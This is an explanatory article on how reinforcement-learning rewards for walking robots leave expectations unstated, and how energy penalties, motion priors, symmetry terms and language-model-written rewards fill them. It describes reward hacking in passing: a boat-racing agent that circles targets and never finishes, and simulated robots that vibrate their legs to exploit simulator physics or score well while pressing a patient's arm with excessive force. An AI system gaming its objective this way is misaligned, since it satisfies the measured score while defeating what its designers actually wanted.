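# Using implicit priors to supply the constraints a reward function leaves out

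## Rewards, unstated expectations and priors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a rule called the reward function scores each step. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to raise its total score. Researchers use the method to train game-playing programs, language models, animated characters and robots.

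A reward function usually covers the task and little else. Someone who wants a robot dog to walk will write a reward for walking speed, but may never specify that it shouldn't shake its own gears loose. Some of their other expectations would be impossible to write down. Animators and roboticists have found that implicit priors, such as a penalty on energy use or recordings of how animals and people move, can supply much of what is missing. Agents trained with these priors often move in a way that looks natural, even though nobody on the project has defined "natural".

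### A robot told to walk at 1 m/s

Suppose a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg is instructed to walk forward at one meter per second. It trains in a physics simulator, where falling over does no damage.

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and responds with an action. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), the state is 30 numbers: the angles and speeds of the 12 joints, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and an on-off reading for each of the four feet that shows whether it touches the ground. The action is 12 numbers, a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller converts into motor torques. The policy is the learned rule that leads from state to action. Here it is a small neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

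After each action comes the reward. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, use a typical one for following a speed command. Leaving aside sideways motion and turning, it amounts to:

reward = exp(−|commanded speed − actual speed|)

A robot moving at exactly the commanded speed earns a reward of 1 per step. At 0.9 m/s it earns about 0.90, and standing still it earns 0.37.

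Training tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) let an episode run for up to 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, so a full episode has 1,000 steps. With the reward above, a robot that holds 1 m/s throughout collects 1,000, and one that holds 0.9 m/s collects about 905. A robot that holds 1 m/s for four seconds and then falls collects 200, because a fall ends the episode. A robot can therefore collect more reward by staying upright, even though the reward has no term for it.

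Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the perfect walk is worth about 100 instead of 1,000, and a reward five seconds away counts for about 8% of its undiscounted value. Discounting changes the totals but adds no information about what people want. The algorithm tries variations in the actions and makes those that led to a higher return more likely, with no other information to guide it.

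### Why many behaviors earn the same return

The reward above depends only on the speed of the trunk. There are many ways to use four legs, and two policies that move the trunk in the same way earn the same return, even if they use the legs very differently.

*Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) makes this point about walking on flat ground, and its measurements show how loose the constraint is. Margolis and Agrawal trained one policy to perform four gaits on command: trot (diagonal legs move together), pace (legs on the same side move together), bound (the front pair alternates with the hind pair) and pronk (a hop on all fours). They also trained a policy with no gait command. The reward shares below come from the flat training environment, and the power figures come from simulated runs at 1 m/s.

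| Gait | Share of maximum speed-tracking reward | Power at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 24 W |
| Pace | 0.91 | 25 W |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 43 W |
| Bound | 0.88 | 39 W |
| No gait commanded | 0.96 | 35 W |

Judged on speed alone, a robot that pronks, or hops on all fours, does about as well as one that trots. The pronk's reward is within a hundredth of the trot's, but it uses almost 80% more power.

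The last row, for a policy left to find its own way of moving, matters more for the argument. That policy tracked speed slightly better than any of the four gaits but used nearly 50% more power than the trot, even though its reward included small penalties on torque and joint speed. Margolis and Agrawal write that, of the many body postures that would solve the training task, such a policy "will simply converge to one at random". That may slightly overstate the randomness, since they also found that trotting and pronking are easier to learn and dominate early in training. Either way, training doesn't favor one behavior over another when both earn the same return, so the result depends on ease of discovery and luck, which have little to do with what the designer had in mind.

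Where two behaviors do differ slightly in reward, training will favor the higher-scoring one even if it is extreme. Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated robot on the task reward alone, and it learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques. At a target speed of 1.2 m/s, it averaged 1.22 m/s, while a second policy, whose reward also favored resemblance to recorded dog motion, averaged 1.11 m/s. Vibrating therefore did better on the only thing the task reward measured. But the vibrating robot's cost of transport, a unitless measure of energy use (power divided by the product of weight and speed), was 6.05, compared with 1.02 for the other. The vibration also exploited inaccuracies in the simulator's physics, so the incomplete reward was not the only cause. The researchers considered the motion too violent to try on a real robot.

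A task reward can favor a style of movement that its designer never chose. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) points out that rewarding a constant trunk speed favors trotting and many small steps, because these keep the trunk from oscillating. Animals seldom walk that way, since holding the trunk's speed constant takes extra effort. Training the robot to reach a position rather than hold a speed produced larger steps and a different gait.

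The evidence is against there being one correct gait that a better task reward could single out. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained a policy to perform 11 gaits under the same reward for speed tracking and smoothness, then compared the gaits by energy use, steadiness of the trunk and smoothness of the joints. Every gait was best for at least one combination of terrain, speed and criterion. The trot kept the trunk steadiest in more than half of the combinations of speed and terrain, but it was the most energy-efficient in only about a quarter. An instruction such as "walk at 1 m/s" does not include a criterion for choosing among gaits, so someone has to supply one.

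### What people expect without stating it

A tacit expectation is a requirement that people have but did not state in the reward. For the walking robot, these might include not hammering the floor, not draining the battery in ten minutes and not frightening people nearby. A reward is underspecified when it gives acceptable and unacceptable behavior the same score because it leaves out what distinguishes them.

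That differs from a reward that favors the wrong thing outright, such as the one for OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which earned points by circling through targets and never finished the race. In practice, the two cases are not always distinct. The speed reward was not meant to depend on how the legs moved, but it slightly favored vibration.

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar gap in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to a contract, using an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it has only the stated reward, which has no term for vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but courts and custom read an implied term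 into it, and she knows that she could lose money, her job or her good name by breaking things.

Writing a complete reward function is unrealistic. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and covering even those they do foresee takes effort. Some leave gaps on purpose because they intend to revise the reward later. For some requirements, nobody knows how to write a reward that an agent can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

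For movement, the requirements that are hard to write down are probably the most important. An engineer who forgot a torque limit can add one, but it is harder to specify that a movement should look natural. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a paper on animating simulated characters, describes measuring naturalness as a fundamental challenge for its field. Symmetry, stability and low effort all help, but they do not suit every behavior, and balancing them can mean new tuning for each task. Most people can spot an unnatural walk at a glance but could not write down the test they used. *LatentMimic* (2026) still describes the control of several walking styles through scalar rewards as "mathematically under-constrained".

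### What counts as a prior

In the broad sense, a prior is any source of preference among behaviors other than the task reward. The preference exists before anyone chooses a task and can stay the same when the task changes. Peng and colleagues use the word similarly for a learned score that estimates how natural a motion is, whether the character is walking to a spot or dribbling a ball.

The word "prior" will remind many readers of Bayesian statistics, where a prior probability measures how plausible a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence to give an updated probability. This is a special case of the broad sense. A prior over behaviors doesn't have to be a probability distribution, but when it is, weighing the task against the prior has an exact probabilistic meaning. An energy penalty in joules, for example, is not a probability. One could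 convert it into a probability by treating high-energy motions as unlikely, but the training works the same either way.

Some authors use "prior" more narrowly. Fu and colleagues describe their robot as learning without any priors, meaning without reference or predefined motions. But their reward penalizes energy use, and that penalty is a prior in the broad sense.

### Putting the two together

The usual way to use a prior in training is to add it to the reward:

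total reward = task weight × task reward + prior weight × prior score

Peng and colleagues describe the two parts as the "what" and the "how". There are three common ways to supply the prior score in movement:

- **Energy cost.** The score falls as the motors do more mechanical work.
- **Similarity to one clip.** The score falls as the agent's pose departs from the matching pose in a single reference motion.
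- **Similarity to a body of clips.** A discriminator, which is a network trained to tell recorded motion from the agent's own, gives a high score to movement that it takes for a recording.

As an invented example, suppose a vibrating gait earns a task reward of 0.98 per step and a trot earns 0.95, while a prior learned from dog recordings scores the vibration at 0.1 and the trot at 0.9. The vibration scores higher on the task reward alone. Escontrela and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for the prior, which would give the vibration about 0.41 and the trot about 0.92. Any prior weight above roughly 1/27 of the task weight would put the trot ahead. Only the ratio of the weights affects which behavior scores higher, and a ratio from one project means little in another because it depends on the units. Fu and colleagues multiply their energy term by 0.04, but that term is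 in watts and can be large.

A prior can change how much task reward a character earns, as well as decide between behaviours that earn the same reward. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated human to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s, weighting the task reward and the prior equally. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, the character achieved 0.90 of the possible task return. With recordings of walking only, it achieved 0.46, because it never ran and could not reach the higher speeds. A recording of a zombie's shamble gave 0.94, though on an easier version of the task with the speed fixed at 1 m/s. The same task reward thus produced very different ways of moving, and a badly matched prior roughly halved the task return.

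Researchers still use the weighted sum in 2026. *TAGA* (2026), on humanoid robots crossing rough ground, adds a motion-capture score to a base reward. *T-GMP* (2026) sums task, smoothness, foothold and style terms, and reports that with the style term, the results depend much less on the exact weights. Margolis and Agrawal instead multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as penalties grow, so that the robot never does better by abandoning the task to avoid them.

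A prior is implicit when it does not describe the wanted behavior, even if someone wrote it as a reward term. Fu and colleagues' energy penalty, for example, multiplies each motor's torque by its joint's speed, adds up the 12 products and makes the total negative. It doesn't mention feet, rhythm or which leg goes first, yet policies trained with it at 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 m/s learned to walk, trot and bounce. Rudin and colleagues include a bonus for longer steps because the result is more visually appealing. That bonus is not implicit because it describes part of the wanted behavior, as do many entries in hand-written lists of rewards and penalties. People can also supply an implicit prior by choosing data. Escontrela and colleagues wrote no description of a gait, but they chose 4.5 seconds of motion data from a German Shepherd.

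## Finding what the reward leaves out

A designer can find out what a task reward omits by training on it alone and watching the result. This takes little time in simulation. Rudin and colleagues trained a quadruped to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics card, though their reward covered more than the task. Anything that looks wrong points to an expectation the reward did not cover. Training several times and watching the robot move at several speeds helps, because some faults appear only in some runs or only when the robot moves slowly.

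### An early experiment with simple rewards

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) asked how well an agent could learn to move from a simple reward if its surroundings were varied enough. They suspected that odd gaits were partly a kind of overfitting. A strange gait may work as well as a sensible one on a flat, unchanging track, but it should do worse on a course with hurdles and gaps.

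They trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a quadruped and a humanoid. The quadruped's reward was:

reward = forward speed + 0.05 × uprightness − 0.01 × (sum of squared motor torques)

Uprightness runs from 1 for a level trunk to −1 for an upside-down one. So even this deliberately simple reward had two small terms that did not measure progress. The humanoid's reward also capped the speed that counted, usually at 4 m/s, and included a small bonus for each step without a fall.

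The two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others. The reward has no term for jumping, crouching or turning. Practice on hurdles also made the gaits sturdier in some tests with changed friction, slopes or motor strength.

The humanoid's movements were less dependable. Heess and colleagues write that it was prone to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits", and its behavior varied a lot between runs with identical settings. They got some good-looking gaits on every terrain, but other runs produced ugly ones. Varied terrain seems to supply only the constraints that it tests, so a gait loses reward for tripping over hurdles but not for looking strange.

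### Why the behavior goes wrong

Most faults at this stage arise because different behaviors earn the same reward, the simulator has errors, or there is no penalty for using the motors. The remedies differ, so it helps to know the cause.

An underspecified reward produces ties between wanted and unwanted behavior, and more training will not remove them. Some of Heess and colleagues' humanoids moved differently but learned equally fast and performed equally well, which suggests a tie. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses scripted behavior to demonstrate ties in the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids. Scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backward or rock in place earned at least 75% of the available reward.

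A policy can also earn reward by exploiting the simulator's approximations of friction and contact, as the vibrating robot in the previous section did. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training so that a trick that depends on one exact setting stops earning reward. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a real quadruped instructed to walk at 2 m/s averaged 1.21 m/s after training with fixed physics, and 1.66 m/s after training with the same reward and randomized physics. But the ranges matter a great deal. When a language model chose them without knowing which values the robot could cope with, 15 of 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot.

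The third cause is that overworking simulated motors carries no penalty unless someone adds one. They do not overheat, wear out or drain a battery. Fu, Kumar and colleagues, for example, saw leg tapping when they left out their energy term. The *DrEureka* experiments suggest how much this can matter. Ma and colleagues had a language model write one reward from the task description alone and another with added instructions about safety, such as stability and smoothness. They trained a policy on each reward with fixed physics. On the real robot, the first policy did not move forward, and the second averaged 1.21 m/s. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors, so a search for high-scoring rewards tends to drop the terms that would prevent it.

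One behavior can have all three causes: the vibrating robot also relied on motors that could shake its legs for free.

### Writing the missing expectations down

The direct remedy is to add a penalty for each fault. Rudin and colleagues' reward has nine terms: two for following the commanded speed and turning rate, six penalties, and a bonus for long steps. Escontrela and colleagues used a longer version as a baseline, with 13 terms besides the two for following commands. The table restates both lists as expectations, with weights scaled so that following the commanded speed has a weight of 1. The lists define some terms differently, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

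| What the term measures | Expectation | Weight, Rudin and colleagues | Weight, Escontrela and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the trunk | Don't bounce | 4 | 2 |
| Roll and pitch rates | Don't rock | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tilt of the trunk | Stay level | none | 0.01 |
| Joint acceleration (Rudin and colleagues add joint speed) | Don't jerk | 0.001 | 0.00000025 |
| Motor torque | Don't strain | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
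| Change in the joint targets | Don't jitter | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Collisions | Don't strike things with the knees or shins | 0.001 | 1 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | Take long steps (bonus) | 2 | 1 |
| Joint angles beyond their limits (two terms) | Keep joints within their range | none | 10 |
| Torque beyond its limit | Don't overload the motors | none | 0.0002 |
| Large contact forces | Don't stamp | none | 1 |
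| Early end of the episode | Don't fall | none | 0.5 |

The weights set how much each expectation counts relative to the others. In Rudin and colleagues' version, missing the commanded speed by 0.1 m/s lowers the reward by about 0.04, and so does moving the trunk up or down at 0.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s of vertical movement, the penalty cancels the whole reward for perfect speed tracking.

Neither list specifies when each foot should move, whether left and right should match, or how high the robot should carry its trunk. Rudin and colleagues deliberately left out anything specific to a gait. Their policies always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or an unreasonably high or low trunk, and the researchers had to tune the weights to remove these artifacts. Both lists also penalize torque but not power, which is what drains a battery.

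### What the list costs

Someone has to foresee the need for each term or add it after seeing the fault. Escontrela and colleagues describe most of the 13 terms as penalties for behaviors that emerge from an underspecified reward, so the list is largely a record of unexpected behaviors people have already seen. A robot with a different body can produce new ones. When Rudin and colleagues moved their setup to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

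Reward terms also interact. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, trained a simulated humanoid with a system that raised the penalties on fast-moving joints partway through training. The humanoid moved more smoothly, but by concentrating its movement in a few joints and holding the rest nearly still. In their main run, joint speeds fell by 35% while torques rose by 6%. Anyone using smoothness as a stand-in for natural movement would need another term to discourage the stiffness.

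Even a single reward term is hard to weight. Fu, He and colleagues report that a large smoothness penalty tends to destabilize early training, while a small one does not reduce the jerkiness. The right value can also change as the policy improves, and it depends on the simulator. Changing only the simulator's time step shifted the measured joint acceleration by a factor of almost five. Their gains in smoothness did not carry over to another simulator or to a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid, even after they rescaled the smoothness term.

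A list can be reused on new robots and stay in use for years, at least among similar quadrupeds. Rudin and colleagues retrained two other versions of their quadruped without changing the reward, even though one carried an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the much lighter Unitree A1, they reduced the torque penalties and made some changes outside the reward. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses a hand-designed reward of this kind as its expert baseline, and the penalties it shares with Escontrela and colleagues' list have identical weights.

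A well-tuned list of reward terms can also produce natural movement. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that researchers have obtained symmetric two-legged walking using only reward design and staged training, without recorded motion. It says the remaining difficulties are reward engineering and keeping the style consistent.

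### Rewards written by language models

Because writing and tuning these lists is slow, researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka automates the trial and error. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and scores the policies on the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and statistics on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 more. With five rounds per search and five searches per task, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

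That comparison used task scores, which can have the same gaps as a task reward. Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. They showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the person's comments, although it ran a bit slower. The language model could turn a complaint about the gait into code, but a person had to watch the video and make the complaint.

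Later systems still have this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods of this type and adds two of its own. Two of its authors watched the trained policies and rated whether each one completed the task and whether it did so in the way they expected. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were 0, the lowest possible. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed instead of walking. In another set of tasks, a robot that was supposed to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

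There were only two raters, both of them also authors, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. But both were highly confident in all their HumanoidBench ratings, and other viewers are very unlikely to find the flailing natural. The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as the methods improve, unless the methods also optimize for naturalness.

A more structured approach had a similar problem. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write conditions in a formal language, such as a limit on the trunk's roll throughout a short time window. They took the numerical limits from runs by expert policies, and the reward measured the margin by which the robot met the conditions. With no gait specified, the simulated robot never fell and met the speed target in every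 test from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s. At 0.3 m/s, though, it kept moving its legs rapidly and its body bobbed up and down, which the researchers call "visibly unnatural and undesirable".

The researchers saw the same fault when GPT-5.5 wrote reward code directly. The resulting policy used less energy than one trained on a standard hand-designed reward at every speed tested, so low energy use does not guarantee a natural gait. Telling GPT-5.5 which gait belonged to which speed helped at low speeds, but the policy then missed the speed target at 1.9 m/s and above. Conditions the researchers wrote by hand produced the right gait and speed throughout.

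Another option is to let a model judge behavior instead of writing code. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of recorded runs on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, then trained a reward on its preferences. The resulting policies followed speed commands about as well as those trained on the expert reward, or better. However, this method still needs a list of criteria, written as three paragraphs of English. The researchers also set the weights by hand, giving smoothness 2.5 times as much weight on stairs and obstacles as on flat or wavy ground. They measured how well the robot followed commands but did not ask anyone whether it looked natural.

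Fu, He and colleagues had four models that can watch video rate clips of a simulated humanoid for aesthetic quality. All four tended to give jerkier movement higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.66. The researchers suspect that large, energetic limb movements come across as confident walking, and smooth, small ones as stiff. Training on such a score could encourage the jerkiness that the penalty lists were meant to remove.

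## Adding an energy penalty

Several penalties in the hand-written lists, such as those on torque, joint acceleration and jitter, discourage wasted effort. An energy penalty does this with a single term. It may also produce natural-looking movement, because animals seem to move in ways that save energy.

### Energy and animal gaits

Horses walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds and gallop at high ones. *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion* (Taylor, 1985) describes a 1981 study by Taylor and Don Hoyt of how much energy horses use in each gait. Each gait had a speed at which covering a given distance took the least metabolic energy, and going faster or slower in the same gait took significantly more. Horses moving over the ground chose these speeds. The minimum energy needed to cover a given distance was the same for all three gaits, so a horse that changes gait as it speeds up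 can avoid the extra energy use of trotting too fast or galloping too slowly.

Something other than saving energy may trigger the change in gait. Taylor also proposed that animals change gait to reduce the peak stress on their muscles. As one dog sped up from a slow trot to a fast one, its peak force on the ground rose from 1.3 to 2.5 times its body weight. When it broke into a slow gallop, the force fell to 1.5 times, although the dog was moving faster. Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, attribute the change to unevenness between strides. These explanations can overlap, since a gait that uses less energy may also be steadier and easier on the muscles. Someone training a robot does not need to know which explanation is right, as long as low-energy movement tends to look like animal movement.

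Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, tested this by calculation. They modeled a person as a point mass on two weightless legs that can change length but have no springs. For a given speed and step length, an optimizer searched for the repeating pattern of leg force that needed the least work. At low speeds it found walking, in which the body swings over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. At high speeds it found running, in which the body bounces from one flight to the next.

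This result arises because a leg's power is its force multiplied by the rate at which its length changes. The leg does no work while its length is fixed, as in the pendulum phase of walking, or while it exerts no force, as in flight. The most efficient gaits join these phases with very short pushes. Keeping the body at a constant height takes more work and never came out as the most efficient option, so a strong penalty on vertical movement, like the ones in the hand-written lists, could make a two-legged robot less energy-efficient.

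In the model, walking uses the least energy up to about 1.9 m/s for someone with legs 0.9 m long, and people switch to running near that speed. But at intermediate speeds the optimizer found a third gait, with both a pendulum phase and a flight phase, that people seem to use very little. Srinivasan and Ruina do not know which of the model's simplifications causes this mismatch.

They also had to impose three limits to get any of these results. Without a maximum leg length, the legs grew until the model moved like a giant spoked wheel, using almost no energy. Without a fixed step length, it could take tiny steps, which used almost no energy because swinging a leg required none. Without a required speed, standing on one leg forever used the least energy. Minimizing energy produces walking and running only after other constraints have ruled out the solutions that use less energy.

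### Cost of transport

The cost of transport, the measure of energy use mentioned earlier, is:

cost of transport = power / (mass × gravity × speed)

Suppose a 12 kg robot uses 120 W to move at 0.9 m/s. Its weight is 12 × 9.81, or about 118 newtons, and multiplying that by its speed gives 106 W. The cost of transport is 120/106, or about 1.13. Dividing the energy used per meter (133 joules) by the weight gives the same answer.

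Two costs of transport are comparable only if they measure energy the same way. A motor's mechanical power (torque times joint speed) is negative when the motor brakes the joint. Fu and colleagues add up the signed values, so braking in one joint offsets driving in another. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds up absolute values, because a braking motor does not recharge the battery. Neither sum includes the electricity a motor uses to hold a load still. A robot that minimizes mechanical work is also not minimizing quite the same thing as a horse, which uses metabolic energy. Taylor compared animals at the speed where they change from a trot to a gallop, and the ratio of metabolic to mechanical power fell from 32 in a 10 g animal to 0.59 in a 100 kg one.

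### Walk, trot and bounce from one reward

Fu and colleagues tested whether an energy penalty would produce different gaits at different speeds in a Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs about 12 kg. Their reward has a term for moving forward, a term for energy and a bonus for staying up. Written out, it is:

reward = −20 × |target speed − actual speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × power + 20 × target speed

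The last part is the survival bonus, which equals 20 times the target speed. A robot that stands still loses the same amount for not moving, so its total is about zero. A robot that walks straight at the target speed keeps the whole bonus and loses only the energy penalty. Moving therefore earns more than standing as long as it takes less than 500 joules per meter, which for this robot is a cost of transport of about 4.2.

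The walk, trot and bounce came from three separate policies, one for each target speed, trained with the same coefficients. The footfall patterns were the same on the real robot as in simulation. The table compares the policies' energy use in simulation with that of a model-based controller, which plans the forces on the ground for a footfall pattern that people choose in advance.

| Target speed | Gait learned | Energy per meter, learned policy | Energy per meter, model-based controller |
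|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned policy used 65% less energy than the model-based controller for the walk and 47% less for the trot, but only 3% less for the bounce. Some savings were to be expected, because the model-based controller did not optimize its leg swings to save energy. The researchers also used that controller to check the gaits, making it walk, trot and bounce over a range of speeds. Each gait used the least energy in only part of the range, much as Hoyt and Taylor had found in horses.

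Fu and colleagues compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravity and hip height. Animals with similar shapes but different sizes tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The real robot's values were 0.059 for the walk, 0.316 for the trot and 1.110 for the bounce, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep at the boundaries between gaits. The researchers chose the three target speeds, which largely fix the Froude numbers, so the match is weaker evidence of similarity to animals than the fact that the policy learned a suitable gait at each speed.

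The energy penalty also replaced several others. Earlier projects had separately penalized torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the actions. Here, all five fell during training, although none was in the reward. For rough terrain, the researchers suggest adding further penalties, such as one on hard impacts with the ground, to protect the robot from wear.

### What the energy penalty did not do alone

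Fu and colleagues got these gaits on slightly uneven ground. When they kept the energy penalty but trained on perfectly flat ground, all 10 runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. In the two examples they illustrate, the robot moves with a tilted body.

The uneven ground made the robot lift its feet. Lifting a foot takes energy, and on flat ground the robot gains little from lifting it more than slightly. On bumpy ground, a foot that stays too low catches, and the robot slows or falls. Fu and colleagues used the terrain instead of the foot-clearance rewards and random pushes that other projects had used to make their robots robust. The resulting gait is a compromise between clearing the bumps and limiting the energy penalty. On much rougher ground, the robot walked irregularly, changing its steps with each obstacle as animals do.

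The setup had other constraints that are easy to overlook. An episode ended if the trunk dropped below 28 cm, rolled by more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) or pitched by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees). The policy could move each joint's target only a limited distance from its standing position, at most 0.4 radians at the knee. These limits rule out crawling and many extreme postures before the energy penalty has any effect.

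The robot first learned to stand still, which used very little energy, and only later began to move and developed a good gait. Standing still was a temporary stage here, but a heavier penalty could make it permanent.

A single policy for all speeds also failed at first. When the researchers trained one on randomly chosen target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and kept trotting at high speeds where they had found that bouncing used less energy. They think the optimization was too hard because the robot had to learn to move and to use several gaits at once. They then trained the new policy to copy the three single-speed policies, and gradually reduced the copying until only the reward guided training. This produced smooth transitions, but it relied on gaits the robot had already learned at three speeds chosen by people.

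### Setting the weight of the energy term

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) point out that designers usually give the energy penalty a low weight because they fear disrupting the main task, and that the penalty then does little to prevent excessive torque. With a higher weight and no other help, their simulated characters typically learned to stand still or fall over slowly.

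They solved this by making the task easier at the start. An invisible spring and damper at the character's pelvis kept it from falling sideways and pushed it forward, so that it could learn to move using little energy before it could balance alone. The training program then reduced the help in stages until none was left. The type of help mattered. In one attempt, the researchers put a wall on each side of the character and slowly moved the walls apart. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell.

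With the gradual help and a symmetry term, a simplified two-legged character walked with an average torque of 2.01 in the researchers' units. Without either, it walked when the researchers cut the energy weight from 0.4 to 0.1, but its motion was jerky and its average torque was 5.96.

The choice of weight is harder when one policy has to cover many speeds. Power rises with speed, so a weight that is right for walking can be too heavy for running. Liang and colleagues found that training with a fixed weight on power was unstable across speeds, and that a given weight usually worked only in a narrow range. They replaced power with energy per distance. For straight-line movement, their energy score is:

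energy score = exp(−power / (1000 × speed))

A robot that uses 120 W at 0.9 m/s scores about 0.88. One that uses 240 W at 1.8 m/s gets the same score, so the robot no longer loses reward just for going faster. This score and the reward for following the commanded speed both run from 0 to 1, which makes their relative weight easier to interpret.

They compared four weights on a simulated Unitree Go1, another small quadruped. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced on all four legs at every speed. At 0.5, it still used much more energy than at 1. At 1, a single policy used a four-beat walk up to about 0.4 m/s, then a two-beat walk, then a trot from about 1.1 m/s, which gained a flight phase from about 1.7 m/s. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 m/s. They advise making the energy reward about as large as the task reward. The same weight and constants also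 worked on a simulated ANYmal C, a different quadruped.

Liang and colleagues trained on flat ground and still got these gaits, whereas all of Fu and colleagues' flat-ground runs failed. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues' reward also penalized collisions, extreme joint positions and rapid changes in action. They say these penalties were necessary because an energy penalty alone did not control the robot's behavior. Rough terrain therefore seems to be only one of several ways to supply the constraints that an energy penalty lacks.

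The two projects also got different results on bouncing. The energy penalty made Fu and colleagues' robot bounce at 1.5 m/s, while Liang and colleagues' robot trotted at that speed with an energy penalty and bounced only without one. The robots and training conditions differed, but the way each project calculated energy may also have contributed. When a bouncing robot lands, its motors brake the fall. This braking lowers the total in Fu and colleagues' signed sum and raises it in Liang and colleagues' sum of absolute values, so the choice of formula can change which gait minimizes energy.

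A designer can also set a limit on energy use instead of choosing a weight for it. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weight of an energy term has no clear physical meaning, and that testing a single value can take hours or days of training. Its method maximizes the task reward subject to a cap on energy use. In effect there is still a weight, but the algorithm adjusts it during training, raising it while the robot exceeds the cap and lowering it when the robot is below the cap. People choose the cap by tightening it step by step. On BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, the resulting policy used 2.3 times less energy than one trained with an ordinary weighted penalty, and about 6 times less than a model-based controller. The robot also learned to step more lightly and keep its knees straighter. As with the quadrupeds, the method included constraints besides energy, in this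 case a reference motion and a requirement that the gait be symmetric.

### Symmetry terms

An energy penalty does not require the left and right legs to do the same thing. Healthy people and animals walk more or less symmetrically, and a limp is one of the first things viewers notice. A reward for symmetry is awkward to write because symmetry can only be judged over a whole stride, and there may be no strides early in training.

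Yu and colleagues avoided this by comparing actions instead of strides. If the character pushes off with its left leg in some pose, it should push off equally hard with its right leg in the mirror image of that pose. Their term measures how far the policy departs from this rule:

symmetry loss = sum over states of |action(state) − mirror(action(mirror(state)))|²

They added it to the training loss, not the reward, because it depends directly on the policy's parameters. The table shows its effect on characters that all had the gradual physical help. An index of 0 means the two legs produced the same average torque.

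| Task | Torque without symmetry loss | Torque with it | Asymmetry index without it | Asymmetry index with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged character, walking | 2.98 | 2.01 | 0.113 | 0.015 |
| Two-legged character, running | 6.05 | 5.57 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, walking | 7.84 | 6.20 | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| Humanoid, running | 18.56 | 17.10 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

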